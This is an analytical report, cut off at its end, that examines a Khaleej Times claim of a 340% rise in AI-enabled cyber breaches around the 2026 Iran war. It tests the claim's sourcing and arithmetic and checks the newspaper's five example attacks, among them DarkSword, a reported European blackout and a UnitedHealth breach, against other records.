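# The claim that AI-enabled breaches rose 340% around the start of the Iran war

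## What the Khaleej Times reported in March 2026

The claim that AI-enabled cyber breaches rose 340% around the start of the Iran war comes from *Billions of dollars at stake* (2026), an article published on 31 March 2026 in the Khaleej Times, an English-language daily in Dubai. The newspaper reported that breaches by attackers using AI had grown 340% in six months, to 4.4 times their earlier number, and that the war had sped up the growth. The figure is not a reliable measurement, because the newspaper named no source for it and searches found no published data that would produce it. There is much better evidence for the broader claim that attackers use AI considerably more than they did. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) reports that AI-driven attacks grew 56% over a year. CrowdStrike, a US security company, reported that operations by attackers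 who use AI grew 89% in a year, according to DIGIT, a technology news site.

*Every Fortune 500 CEO's nightmare* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel began a joint attack on Iran on 28 February 2026, and that Iran responded with waves of missiles. Fortune (2026) reported that the Gulf states soon faced physical strikes on cloud data centres, which run other organisations' software, and a surge in cyberattacks.

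### The statements and their attribution

The article makes five statistical or causal statements, and they do not all rest on the same authority.

| Statement | Attribution in the article |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled breaches rose 340% in the past six months | None |
| State hackers and criminals accelerated the rise at the start of the war | None, though an expert makes a similar point in a quotation |
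| Large multinationals lose an average of $7.2 million per breach, up 48% in 18 months | A study by Rayad Group, a firm in the United Arab Emirates |
| AI-enabled intrusions go undetected for a median of 387 days | The same study |
| Breach costs worldwide passed $52 billion in 2025 and could reach $78 billion in 2026 | Unnamed "studies" and "projections" |

The Khaleej Times gives the 340% figure without naming a source. The paragraph before it attributes a general remark about rising costs to "analysts", and the paragraph after it quotes the Rayad study, so readers will naturally assume that all three come from the same source. That may be right, since a reporter working from the study could easily have taken the figure from it without crediting it. But the article does not establish this, and it omits the information needed to interpret the percentage: which countries or companies the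 count covers, who did the counting, and what earlier level the six months are compared with.

The Khaleej Times gave no number with the statement about the war. Showing that a rise sped up on 28 February would require weekly or monthly counts from before and after that date, and the newspaper printed neither. It quoted the opinion of Rayad Kamal Ayub, a Dubai security specialist, who told the reporter that the conflict had "catalysed the wholesale weaponisation of AI" by governments and criminals alike. Counting back from 31 March, about five of the six months had passed before the first strike on Iran, so the war could account for little of the period. The newspaper itself cautioned that the cyberwarfare "did not happen overnight or just last month". The headline, which describes a surge "amid" a war, suggests a closer connection than the article claims.

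The sentence that Khaleej Times took from the Rayad study gives two figures, and only the 387 days concerns AI. The $7.2 million is the mean loss per breach at large multinational organisations, whatever method the attackers used, so citing it as the cost of an AI-enabled breach misreads the article. A few very large losses can raise a mean, whereas a median of 387 days would require half of the intrusions in the sample to have lasted at least that long.

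On its own, the $7.2 million figure is plausible. IBM (2026) put the global average cost of a breach at a record $4.99 million, up 12% in a year, and its average for the United States was $11.5 million, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Costs for large multinationals could fall between the two.

The 48% increase implies a loss of about $4.9 million some 18 months earlier. That is very close to a figure in the Khaleej Times' *Passwords hacked worldwide* (2025), where a software executive put the average cost of a data breach, for organisations in general, at $4.88 million. The match may be a coincidence. If it is not, part of the 48% would reflect a switch from organisations of every size to large multinationals, which have more to lose, rather than growth in losses. Only the study's baseline could show which is the case.

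The newspaper did not break down the 387-day median by industry, region or type of attack. It described five recent attacks as the most notorious of the period, and said that intruders went unnoticed for 92 days in one and 127 days in another. Both figures are less than a third of the median, which is odd, although two cases cannot refute it.

The global totals are the least traceable of the five statements, because the newspaper named neither the studies nor the forecasters. Without those names, nobody can check what the $52 billion total includes or whether the $78 billion forecast counts the same things. Such totals depend almost entirely on what they include. In June 2025, the same newspaper's article on passwords cited an estimate from the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures that cybercrime would cost the world $10.5 trillion by 2025, roughly two hundred times the $52 billion. The two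 figures need not conflict, because cybercrime includes fraud, extortion and much else besides breaches.

### Attacks, incidents and breaches

In its headline, the Khaleej Times reported a 340% rise in "cyberattacks", but in the text it reported that rise in breaches. The numbers of attacks and breaches differ by many orders of magnitude and can move in opposite directions, though the two words are nearly interchangeable in everyday English.

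The broadest category is the attack attempt, which is any hostile act that a defender's systems log, whether or not it succeeds. Most attempts are automated. A program that tries the same stolen password on ten thousand accounts can leave ten thousand entries in a log, and a firewall may stop every one of them. This explains the numbers that Fortune gave for the United Arab Emirates, where daily attempts, including failed ones, rose from roughly 200,000 to as many as 700,000 in the months around the war.

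An incident is an event that compromises the security of a system or its data. A website knocked offline by a flood of junk traffic has suffered an incident, even if the attackers saw no files. A breach is an incident in which investigators confirm that an intruder reached protected data. Breaches are comparatively rare and come to light slowly, because someone has to discover the intrusion and work out what the intruder touched. The study's 387-day figure is for dwell time, the time between entry and discovery. Long dwell times make recent breach counts incomplete, because some intrusions that began last month won't be discovered until next year.

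The body of the article says that breaches rose 340%, and this is the claim that needs testing. It would mean that more than four times as many organisations, or close to it, had lost control of their data. That is a much stronger claim than a 340% rise in attempts, which could come from a few attackers running their software more often.

In this report, an AI-enabled breach is one in which the attacker used AI at some stage, but organisations that count such breaches disagree about how much use is enough and what proof to require. IBM's survey, as Alston & Bird summarise it, includes deepfake impersonation (synthetic video or audio of a real person), malicious software that uses AI, and phishing messages written by AI. CrowdStrike's 89% figure is based on whether the attacker uses AI, not whether each attack does, so it may include operations in which AI played little part. Khaleej Times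 described events as "AI-powered", "AI-fueled", "AI-enabled" and "AI-driven" in a single article without defining any of these terms.

The number of AI-enabled breaches can vary greatly depending on how the term is defined. The software company Kaseya reported that 83% of phishing campaigns now contain AI-generated text, according to the Khaleej Times' *How AI is boosting cybercrime and why enterprises are not keeping pace* (2026). If AI-generated text in a phishing email is enough to qualify, most breaches that begin with phishing are already AI-enabled, and a steep rise may reflect little more than criminals adopting the same writing tools as everyone else. The count will be far smaller if the term means malicious software that makes its own decisions inside a victim's network.

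### Rayad Group and its study

Little public information is available about Rayad Group. In March 2026, Khaleej Times described it only as a UAE-based firm that had carried out a digital forensic study. The newspaper's May 2026 article on enterprise security placed the firm in Dubai and named its managing director as Rayad Kamal Ayub, whom the March article quotes at length. The password article of June 2025 had also given him that title. But the March article introduced Ayub simply as a "cybersecurity expert", leaving readers to guess the connection from the shared name. This makes the study and the expert look like independent sources, although both come from the same firm.

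Ayub made sweeping claims to the reporter. He said that deepfakes that defeat identity checks, AI-written exploits for previously unknown software flaws, and malicious programs that change themselves as they run were all "happening daily". He also said that the defences companies relied on 18 months earlier were now "completely obsolete". He urged companies to adopt zero-trust architecture (a design in which a network keeps checking every user and device, including those already inside) and software that uses AI to spot unusual behaviour. Much of this advice is common in the industry. None of his remarks help establish whether breaches rose by 340% or by some other amount.

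It is unclear what the firm sells. The three articles do not describe its products, clients or size, and more than a dozen web searches on the firm and on Ayub turned up no company website, though the search index may have missed one. In June 2025 Ayub advised organisations to hire professionals or cybersecurity companies to look after their databases, but that general advice does not establish what his own business does. A commercial interest would not set Rayad Group apart either, since IBM and CrowdStrike also sell security services and publish alarming statistics every year. Rayad Group differs from them in how much an outsider can inspect. Alston & Bird could tell its readers that IBM's figures came from 602 organisations, each of which had suffered a data security incident between March 2025 and February 2026. Because the sample and dates are known, readers can question the survey,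 including how its respondents knew that AI was involved.

The same searches found no published copy of the Rayad study, and Khaleej Times did not link to it or give its title, date, sample size, period of study or method. The study may still exist. Forensic firms often keep their casework confidential, and the firm could have given the report to a journalist or client without posting it online. But outside readers cannot check the cost and detection figures.

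The missing sample size matters because a large percentage increase can come from a handful of cases. A digital forensics study, which examines machines and logs after an intrusion to reconstruct what the intruder did, usually draws on the firm's own cases, and a single firm may handle few. If the 340% came from Rayad Group's casework, an increase from 5 cases to 22 would be enough to produce it. A firm's count of AI-enabled breaches can also rise because it has won new customers or because investigators have started looking for signs of AI that they used to ignore. The same percentage would deserve serious attention if it came from a sample of several thousand breaches, gathered in the same way throughout.

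Ayub's other appearances in the newspaper add nothing about the 340% figure. In June 2025 he commented on the discovery of 16 billion exposed login records by Cybernews, a security news and research site. In May 2026, a month after the 340% article and on much the same subject, he relied on other companies' numbers: a 44% increase in attacks on public-facing applications, from IBM's X-Force research team, and CrowdStrike's finding that intruders need only about 29 minutes to spread from the first machine they enter. Khaleej Times did not quote him on his own firm's study or mention the 340% figure. The article was an obvious occasion to bring the study up again, and perhaps to say more about it, but the omission means little because reporters choose which quotations to print and a spokesman may prefer to cite well-known names.

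### How the figure spread

A few searches in English for repeats of the 340% figure found only one, in a post titled *AI and Cybersecurity* on a free blogging site. The post says the newspaper's article came out "on Tuesday", which suggests that the blogger was writing within days of it. The searches did not cover Arabic or other languages, or look for uses of the figure before 31 March, so the claim may have spread more widely or be older than the article.

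The blog post credits the 340% figure to the Rayad study, but the Khaleej Times gave no source for it. The post also describes the study as "published by the Khaleej Times", although the newspaper had only quoted a sentence from it. Someone summarising in a hurry could easily make both mistakes, but they make an unsourced figure look like a published research finding. A reader who saw the post first would have no reason to suspect that the blogger had added the attribution.

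*AI and Cybersecurity* also presents the figure alongside statistics that were not in the original. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted more than 60 groups aligned with Iran that mobilised on Telegram within hours of the first strikes. DigiCert, another security company, tracked nearly 5,800 attacks by about 50 groups with ties to Iran. Mohammed Al Kuwaiti, chairman of the UAE's Cyber Security Council, said the country faced 500,000 to 700,000 attacks a day and that actors linked to Iran had used ChatGPT and similar tools for reconnaissance, phishing and writing malware.

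These statements are attributable, and they make it reasonable to believe that hostile activity was intense after 28 February. However, none of them gives a count of breaches or separates attacks that used AI from those that did not. Al Kuwaiti's remark about ChatGPT comes closest, but it describes what certain attackers did, not how often they succeeded. The post also reports that researchers at Google and at the mobile security firm Lookout had independently confirmed one of the newspaper's five example attacks as a set of exploits against iPhones. This is useful evidence about that attack but not about a rate of growth, and the newspaper was the blogger's only source for the 340% figure.

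## What the figures would imply if they were right

Outside readers can't inspect the Rayad study, but they can work out what the figures printed in the newspaper imply. If AI-enabled breaches rose by 340% in six months, other numbers must have changed too, some of them noticeably. The arithmetic doesn't rule out the rise, but the rise fits the public breach counts only if AI-enabled breaches were rare to begin with, or if very large numbers of attackers who already broke into companies by other means switched to AI. The link to the war is weaker still, because the 387-day detection figure counts against it.

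### How fast the growth would be

A 4.4-fold increase spread evenly over six months is growth of 28% a month (1.28⁶ ≈ 4.4), which doubles the count about every 2.8 months. Another six months at the same pace would make it a 19-fold increase in a year.

By comparison, Security Today (2026) reported from CrowdStrike's data that AI-enabled attacks rose 89% in a year, equivalent to about 37% in six months, or a doubling every 13 months. The 340% figure implies growth nearly five times as fast, though the two figures do not contradict each other because CrowdStrike counts something different.

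The 19-fold figure also depends on what "in the past six months" means. The newspaper may have meant a comparison with the six months just before, or with the same six months a year earlier. If it meant the same months a year earlier, the count grew 4.4-fold over a whole year and doubled every 5.6 months, which would still be very fast but much less extraordinary.

### Why the starting count matters

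The smallest counts that give a rise of exactly 340% are 5 and 22, and chance has a large effect on numbers that low. If breaches occur independently of one another, the 95% confidence interval for the true increase would run from about 70% to more than 1,000%. For a rise from 500 to 2,200, it would run from roughly 300% to 385%.

A large increase in recorded breaches would not prove that the risk had risen if the way of counting had changed. In *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023) examined why research on breach trends reaches conflicting conclusions. They point out that new reporting laws, growing media attention and additional data sources can all raise the number of recorded breaches while the underlying risk stays the same. To avoid this problem, they used breach notices filed under the notification laws of eight US states,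 and found that breach frequency was fairly stable before 2020 and rose afterwards.

For a single forensic firm, the equivalent problem is a change in its caseload. Suppose that during the six months a firm doubled its number of clients and went from checking half of its cases for signs of AI to checking all of them. Each change would double the count, so together they would multiply it by four. A 340% increase multiplies the count by 4.4, which would leave a real increase of only 10%.

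### What else would have changed

If 16 of 100 breaches in the earlier period were AI-enabled, a 340% rise would multiply that number by 4.4, to about 70. Sixteen is a plausible starting point because IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) gives a share of about 25% after a 56% rise, and 25 divided by 1.56 is 16. If the number of other breaches stayed at 84, the total would reach about 154, a 54% increase, and AI-enabled breaches would make up 46% of it.

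The result is very sensitive to the starting share:

| AI-enabled share at the start | Rise in all breaches | AI-enabled share six months later |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 4% |
| 5% | 17% | 19% |
| 16% | 54% | 46% |
| 50% | 170% | 81% |

Organisations that count breaches would easily overlook a 3% rise, but they would notice a 54% rise. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit, tracks public reports of data compromises. The HIPAA Journal's *ITRC* (2025) gives the Center's counts for April to September 2025, which total 1,748. The Center's *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026) gives 3,322 for the whole year, and subtracting the nine-month total of 2,563 leaves 759 for October to December. Its *When, Not If* (2026) adds 780 for January to March 2026. The United States therefore had 1,539 reported compromises in the six months that the Khaleej Times described, 12% fewer than in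 the previous six months. A 54% rise would have brought the count to about 2,700.

Australia's figures moved in the opposite direction, but by much less. OAIC's *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025* reports that the country's privacy regulator received 1,205 breach notifications that year, and OAIC's *Latest Notifiable Data Breach statistics for January to June 2025* puts 532 of them in the first half. That leaves 673 for the second half, a rise of about 27%. Only October to December falls within the newspaper's six months, so the comparison is loose.

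The most questionable assumption is that the other 84 breaches stayed constant. Criminals who once wrote their own phishing emails may have started using a chatbot, in which case AI-enabled breaches would replace ordinary ones and the total need not change. If the total stayed at 100, the AI-enabled share would jump from 16% to 70%. If it fell 12%, as it did in the United States, breaches without AI would have had to drop from 84 to about 18 in half a year. Forensic investigators should have noticed such a drastic change in criminal habits. The public would have learned little about it from breach notices, since 70% of those that the Identity Theft Resource Center tracked in 2025 contained no information about the attack.

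A 340% rise multiplies the number of AI-enabled breaches by 4.4. If they made up more than about 23% of all breaches at the start, they would end up outnumbering the original total, so the total would have to rise even if AI-enabled breaches replaced every other kind. A definition broad enough to include any phishing email with AI-generated text could easily put the starting share above that level. The broader the definition, the harder it is to reconcile a 340% rise with flat or falling breach counts.

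Some breaches from the winter would be reported late and appear only in later counts, which is a partial defence of the claim. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026) recorded a jump to 1,029 compromises in April to June, after the newspaper's article appeared. That was 13% more than in the same quarter of 2025, but far short of 54%.

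### How much the war could have contributed

Only one of the six months fell in wartime, so the war would have needed an enormous effect to produce the rise alone. Suppose there was 1 AI-enabled breach a month in the earlier six months, and that this rate continued from October to February. A 340% rise would take the six-month total from 6 to 26.4. October to February would account for 5 of those breaches, leaving 21.4 for March, more than 21 times the normal number. The Khaleej Times made the weaker claim that the war accelerated a rise already under way. That would require a smaller jump in March, but a smaller jump would also contribute less to the six-month increase.

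At the reported median of 387 days, half of the AI-enabled intrusions that began on 28 February 2026 would still be hidden on 22 March 2027. If the chance of discovery is the same every day, defenders would have found only about 5% of them by the time the article appeared on 31 March 2026. Even at the mean of 183 days to identify a breach, which SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* took from IBM's survey, they would have found about 16%.

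Insurers face this problem routinely. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, estimated from a large set of US cyber events that organisations discover just 8% to 18% of them right away. They correct recent counts by dividing the number reported so far by the proportion that should have come to light by then. In their data this turned an apparent decline in recent months into an increase, so long delays tend to hide growth, and the true rise in AI-enabled breaches could in principle be larger than the reported one. However, when only 5% of cases have surfaced, each extra discovery adds 20 cases to the estimate. A count taken one month into the war could therefore provide very little evidence about how breaches changed during it.

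Destructive attacks are an exception, because a company whose computers have all been erased knows about it the same morning. Wipers, malicious programs that destroy data, were used in this war. *UAE cybersecurity chief on methods Iran used to target nation during conflict* (Al Shouk, 2026) reports the chief's statement that such software aimed to erase systems and cause maximum disruption. In the Khaleej Times' own account of an attack on European energy companies, the malware lay dormant for only 11 days before it struck. A wartime surge in such attacks could have been visible by the end of March, but it would also have filled the sample with very short detection times. With a median of 387 days, at most half of the cases can have had such short times.

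If the 387 days describes the same cases, the 340% figure also can't be defended on the grounds that the study dated each breach by when the intruder got in, and so measured attackers' activity rather than the pace of discovery. Comparing October 2025 to March 2026 with the previous six months would then mean counting only intrusions that began on or after 1 April 2025. The oldest of these would have been 364 days old on 31 March 2026, so none could have gone undetected for 387 days.

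If the study instead used discovery dates, both figures could come from the same cases, but at least half of those intrusions would have begun by 9 March 2025, almost a year before the war. The remaining possibility is that the median comes from a larger or older group of cases, and nobody can tell whether it applies to the recent ones.

A long median detection time is surprising in any fast-growing category. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, using outbreaks as their example. When cases are multiplying, most are recent, and researchers know about only those recent cases that had short delays. In a fast-growing epidemic with long delays, ignoring this can make the average delay look as little as half its true length. If AI-enabled intrusions were growing 28% a month,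 their observed detection times should likewise have been shorter than the true ones. An observed median of 387 days would mean that the true median was even longer, or that growth was much slower.

### The starting cost

A 48% rise to $7.2 million implies a starting cost of about $4.86 million (7.2 ÷ 1.48). Both inputs are rounded, so the starting cost could be anywhere from $4.81 million to $4.92 million.

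The $4.88 million average that the newspaper had printed in 2025 lies within that range. It matches the global figure in IBM's *Escalating Data Breach Disruption Pushes Costs to New Highs* (2024), which was IBM's latest at the end of September 2024, 18 months before the article on the 340%. The match does not establish that anyone measured the 48% rise from IBM's average, because estimates of average breach costs often fall between $4 million and $5 million, and a firm using only its own cases could arrive at $4.86 million independently. IBM's average fell to $4.44 million in 2025, as Kessem (2025) noted in *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, and rose to $4.99 million in 2026, an increase far smaller than 48%.

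The newspaper's global totals rise by 50%, from $52 billion in 2025 to $78 billion in 2026. If the cost of a typical breach grew at the same rate as the multinationals' losses, about 30% a year, the number of breaches would need to grow by only 15% to produce that rise. The unnamed forecasters do not seem to have expected AI-enabled breaches to quadruple every six months, unless those breaches were a tiny fraction of the total. They may also have been working from entirely different data.

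### What the study would have to publish

Checking the 340% would not require confidential case files. A page of basic information would be enough:

- The number of AI-enabled breaches in each of the two periods, and the number of all breaches, so that readers can see both the starting count and the share.
- The dates of both periods, and whether a breach belongs to the day the intruder entered, the day of discovery or the day of disclosure. Testing the claim about the war also needs monthly counts.
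- The sample: how many organisations, in which countries and industries, how the firm came to investigate them, and whether its client list grew.
- The test that investigators used to decide that an attacker had used AI, and whether they applied it in the same way throughout.

The 387-day median needs its own number of cases and the range of dates they cover.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple method for such counts. An analyst first writes down a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. For the Khaleej Times' claim, the question might be how many Gulf companies with more than 1,000 employees and customer data stored online suffered a breach with confirmed AI use in each six-month period. The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure separately,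 because a raw count mixes together how often harm occurs, how many people or organisations could suffer it, and how readily anyone reports it. If the evidence cannot narrow an estimate to within two orders of magnitude, the paper recommends giving no estimate.

Whether the figure holds up probably depends most on the test for AI use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that incident reports and threat intelligence rarely allow analysts to attribute a trend to AI with confidence, since unrelated factors could produce the same trend. Outsiders can check a method once they can read it, as they did with a working paper from MIT's business school. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) put the AI-driven share of ransomware attacks at about 80%. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, security experts who read the paper ridiculed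 its methods and objected that it offered no proof, and the school withdrew it.

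## The five attacks given as examples

The Khaleej Times illustrated the 340% rise with five attacks, one for each month from November 2025 to March 2026. Only one, DarkSword, has independent documentation, and the researchers who discovered it describe a very different attack. The newspaper's account of a huge blackout in February conflicts with records from grid operators and security agencies. It also wrongly called a breach at UnitedHealth the largest healthcare breach on record. An earlier breach at a UnitedHealth subsidiary affected more than twice as many people. Web searches found no independent record of the UnitedHealth breach itself, of a fraud at JPMorgan Chase, or of malware called PharmaSiphon.

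A record that contradicts a claim is direct evidence against it, but a missing record is evidence against it only to the extent that a real event would have left one. The lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence against a blackout in three countries, which can't go unreported, than against a theft of a drug company's research, which the company can keep secret for years.

| Example | Records a real event would leave | Result |
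|---|---|---|
| DarkSword, March 2026 | Technical reports, security patches, government alerts | Real attack, but records contradict the account of its targets and its use of AI |
| Blackout in Germany, France and the Netherlands, February 2026 | Grid operators' reports, an official inquiry, worldwide news | Contradicted |
| UnitedHealth, January 2026 | An entry on the US health department's breach list, company filings, letters to patients | "Largest on record" contradicted; no record found of the breach |
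| JPMorgan Chase, December 2025 | A statement by the bank, possibly a filing | No record found |
| PharmaSiphon, November 2025 | Possibly a published malware analysis | No record found |

### DarkSword

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) came out on 18 March 2026, alongside reports by the mobile security companies Lookout and iVerify. DarkSword is an exploit chain, a series of software flaws that an attacker uses one after another to get deeper into a device. It uses six flaws to take over an iPhone when the owner visits a web page the attackers control or have tampered with.

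Google had seen several groups use DarkSword since at least November 2025. One lured people in Saudi Arabia with a Snapchat-themed website. Attacks in Turkey and Malaysia came from PARS Defense, a Turkish company that sells surveillance tools, or its customers. A suspected Russian espionage group planted DarkSword on Ukrainian websites. Lookout's *Attackers Wielding DarkSword Threaten iOS Users* (2026) identifies two of these as the sites of a regional news agency and an appeals court.

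The Khaleej Times instead described an attack on iPhones and corporate Windows computers that compromised more than 62,000 devices across North America and Europe. All three research teams describe an attack on iPhones alone. The chain depends on flaws in Apple's software, so it could not have worked on Windows. Of the four countries Google named, none is in North America and only Ukraine is wholly in Europe.

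A search for victim counts found no source for the newspaper's figure of 62,000 devices. iVerify's *DarkSword Exploit* (2026) estimates that the attack could affect up to 270 million devices, but that is the number at risk, not the number attacked. Lookout reported evidence of one possible infection, on the phone of an employee at a Ukrainian food manufacturer. The true number of victims is probably much higher, but neither company published a count. The newspaper also put losses at more than $1 billion, or about $16,000 per device. Losses on that scale are conceivable because DarkSword searches phones for cryptocurrency wallets, but neither company published an estimate of losses.

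Schneier (2026), in *DarkSword Malware*, noted that a version of DarkSword leaked onto the internet a week after the malware's discovery became public and that attackers were using it more broadly. That wider use could have produced victims in many more countries, but the leak came less than a week before the newspaper's article, which described infections building up over several weeks.

There is evidence that AI helped write parts of DarkSword. On the attackers' server, Lookout found a page for receiving stolen files with a folder emoji in its heading and a checkmark symbol, both common in code that chatbots write. Patterns in some of the code that runs on the phone also suggested that a language model had helped write it. Lookout concluded that the suspected Russian group had probably acquired a professionally built kit from a third party and may have used AI to add functions it lacked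 the experience to write. A previous owner could also have made those additions. A Lookout researcher told CyberScoop for *Second iOS exploit kit now in use by suspected Russian hackers* that this use of AI makes advanced phone exploits accessible to less skilled attackers. iVerify did not mention AI in its summary.

The newspaper reported malware that used generative AI to devise an exploit chain for each device as it went along. But in the code that Google analysed, the developers had prepared exploits in advance for particular versions of the iPhone's operating system, and a few lines of ordinary code chose between them. In two of the versions of the malware that Google saw in November 2025, this selection failed, and the code sent every phone the same exploit, whichever release of the operating system it ran. *Three lessons from DarkSword*, by Jamf, which makes software for managing Apple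 devices, counts 28 phone models and six releases of the operating system. To support them all, the developers had to cater for 156 versions of the phones' built-in software, which would have been unnecessary if the malware could design its own exploits on the spot.

DarkSword would still count as AI-enabled if the term covers any use of AI at any stage. It is a fair example of attackers using chatbots as programming assistants, which is less alarming than what the Khaleej Times described and probably much more common.

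DarkSword is a poor example of an attack that the Iran war set off. Attackers were using it almost four months before the first strike on Iran, and the researchers connected it with a Turkish company and a suspected Russian group.

The attack also left the kind of public record one would expect. Lookout's *"DarkSword" Exploit Kit* (2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added three of the six flaws to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. It did so two days after the first reports appeared, and gave federal agencies until 3 April to fix them.

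### The blackout of February 2026

The Khaleej Times reported that state-linked hackers crippled energy infrastructure across Europe on 14 February 2026. It said they used live deepfake video of regulatory officials to get into the control systems of 47 facilities in Germany, France and the Netherlands. Malware called TitanStrike reportedly analysed those systems for 11 days, then caused grid failures that left 14 million people without power for up to 72 hours. It is unclear whether 14 February was the date of the intrusion or the blackout. If it was the intrusion, the blackout would have begun around 25 February.

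Either way, it would have been one of the worst blackouts in modern European history. Fourteen million people without power for 72 hours comes to about 1 billion person-hours. The blackout across Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 affected almost 60 million people, and the last of them got their electricity back after about 17 hours, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). That is also about 1 billion person-hours at most.

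ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's electricity grid operators, published a 49-member expert panel's final report on the Iberian blackout. When it presented the findings, ENTSO-E explained that such panels are compulsory after any major grid incident. An outage affecting 14 million people in three countries would almost certainly have required one.

Far smaller outages also leave plenty of evidence. On 3 January 2026, arsonists set fire to a cable bridge in Berlin and cut power to about 100,000 people. OSW's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026) reports that the city declared a major emergency and that around 40 soldiers joined the relief effort. Federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation within three days, according to DW's *German prosecutors open terror probe into Berlin blackout* (2026). The grid operator, Stromnetz Berlin, described the cut of around 100 hours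 as the longest in the city's post-war history in *Electricity is now restored for everyone* (2026). The blackout described in the Khaleej Times would have affected 140 times as many people six weeks later, partly in Germany.

Security agencies and researchers recorded no such event. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, reviewed 303 public reports for its *Cyber Brief (February 2026)* (2026) and listed two disruptive attacks in Europe that month. One was a denial-of-service attack on the ticketing and travel information systems of Deutsche Bahn, the German railway. The other was a ransomware attack on Conpet, a Romanian oil pipeline operator, which disrupted office computers but not the pipelines' control systems. The same brief covers an AI-assisted break-in to a company's cloud account, so the analysts were not ignoring AI.

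The railway attack was international news, and Connor (2026) reported it for the German broadcaster DW on 18 February in *Deutsche Bahn says cyberattack hit ticket and info systems*. If the blackout had started on 14 February, some of the 14 million would have got their power back only the day before that report. *Threat Intelligence News* (Check Point Research, 2026), a security company's list of the top attacks of 16 to 22 February, opened with the exposure of data on 1.2 million French bank accounts.

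Zettl-Schabath, Hemmelskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Conflict Briefing*, used a university-led database of cyber incidents to summarise the first quarter of 2026. The database gained 187 operations in those three months, including 14 against France and 10 against Germany. The briefing includes an attack on a bus company in Greenland but no blackout.

Grid operators' accounts of the winter also show no sign of it. ENTSO-E's *Summer Outlook 2026* (2026) reports no adequacy problems in the winter of 2025–26, meaning no shortage of electricity to meet demand. This is only indirect evidence about sabotage, but ENTSO-E's *Summer Outlook 2026 Country Comments* (2026) also covers unusual events. Estonia's entry, for example, describes the sudden loss of two power links to Finland on 20 January, although this never endangered the country's supply. Germany's entry calls the winter "uncritical",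 and France's reports no adequacy issues. Neither mentions millions of people losing power.

A web search found no other page that used the name TitanStrike. ZeroFox, a security company, did record hostile activity around the right date. On 13 and 14 February, a pro-Russian group claimed to have carried out denial-of-service attacks on organisations in Ukraine and France, including Ukraine's nuclear power company. Even if the claim was true, such attacks are much less serious than taking control of 47 energy facilities.

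The attack on Poland's energy sector is well documented. On 29 December 2025, hackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q1 2026* (2026) summarises the investigations, which found data-wiping malware on the computers of one energy company. The Polish government said the attacks caused no blackout, and CERT-EU reported that they did not disrupt the national energy supply.

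Poland's energy minister spoke about the attack at a press conference on 13 January, the security company ESET published an analysis ten days later, and the national response team issued a full incident report on 30 January. Zettl-Schabath and colleagues describe a public disagreement over which Russian group was responsible. All this came within about five weeks of a failed attack on one country's grid. It isn't credible that a successful attack on three countries left no trace outside one newspaper.

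The Khaleej Times may have relied on a garbled account of the Polish attack, since both stories involve destructive malware, dozens of energy sites and suspected state hackers. If so, the newspaper got the countries, the date and the outcome wrong. The claim that AI was involved would also need another explanation, because Zettl-Schabath and colleagues discuss the Polish attack at some length without mentioning AI.

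The newspaper quoted one person on the blackout, Dr. Sarah Chen, who called the deepfakes "absolutely flawless". It described her as a renowned cybersecurity expert but did not give her employer, university or country. Many people share that name, so readers can't identify her. They also can't tell how she came to see the videos.

A blackout on the scale the newspaper described did not happen. Someone may still have used a deepfake to trick an energy company that winter, and the company may have kept it quiet.

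### UnitedHealth

The Khaleej Times reported that UnitedHealth Group, a giant US health insurer, revealed on 9 January 2026 that a breach had exposed the personal information of 89 million patients. It called this the largest healthcare data breach on record, but an earlier breach at UnitedHealth was larger. The February 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes medical payments, affected 192.7 million people, according to the US health department's public list of breaches.

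There may still have been a breach in January 2026, since journalists often exaggerate the rank of a real event. The better test is whether the breach left the records that US law requires. Healthcare organisations have 60 days from discovering a breach of 500 or more people's data to notify the patients and the health department, which then publishes it. By the newspaper's dates, that deadline would have passed by about 10 March, three weeks before the article appeared. Listed companies must also tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, as a breach of 89 million patients' data surely would be.

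Web searches found no independent report of the breach, but they did not cover the health department's list or UnitedHealth's filings, which could settle whether it happened. Until someone checks them, the breach belongs among the claims with no known record. Its claimed rank is wrong either way.

The newspaper's timeline is another reason for doubt. The paper reported that the intrusion began in October 2025 and went unnoticed for 92 days, so UnitedHealth could not have discovered it before 1 January. That would have left the company at most eight days to investigate and to count 89 million patients. After the Change Healthcare attack, UnitedHealth took about eight months to give the health department its first realistic total, 100 million, and later raised it twice. A company can announce a rough estimate sooner, but eight days would be remarkably fast.

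Even if the breach were real, the role of AI would be hard to confirm. The newspaper described "AI-enhanced credential-stuffing", in which attackers try passwords stolen from one service on accounts at another. In this case, AI supposedly imitated how certain users behave. The health department's list has a broad category for hacking but does not record whether the hackers used AI, so an entry for 89 million patients would confirm the breach but not that it was AI-enabled.

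The newspaper's heading for this example also mentions $438 million, but the text below it doesn't explain the figure. It could be the cost of the response, the forecast cost of lawsuits or something else.

### JPMorgan Chase

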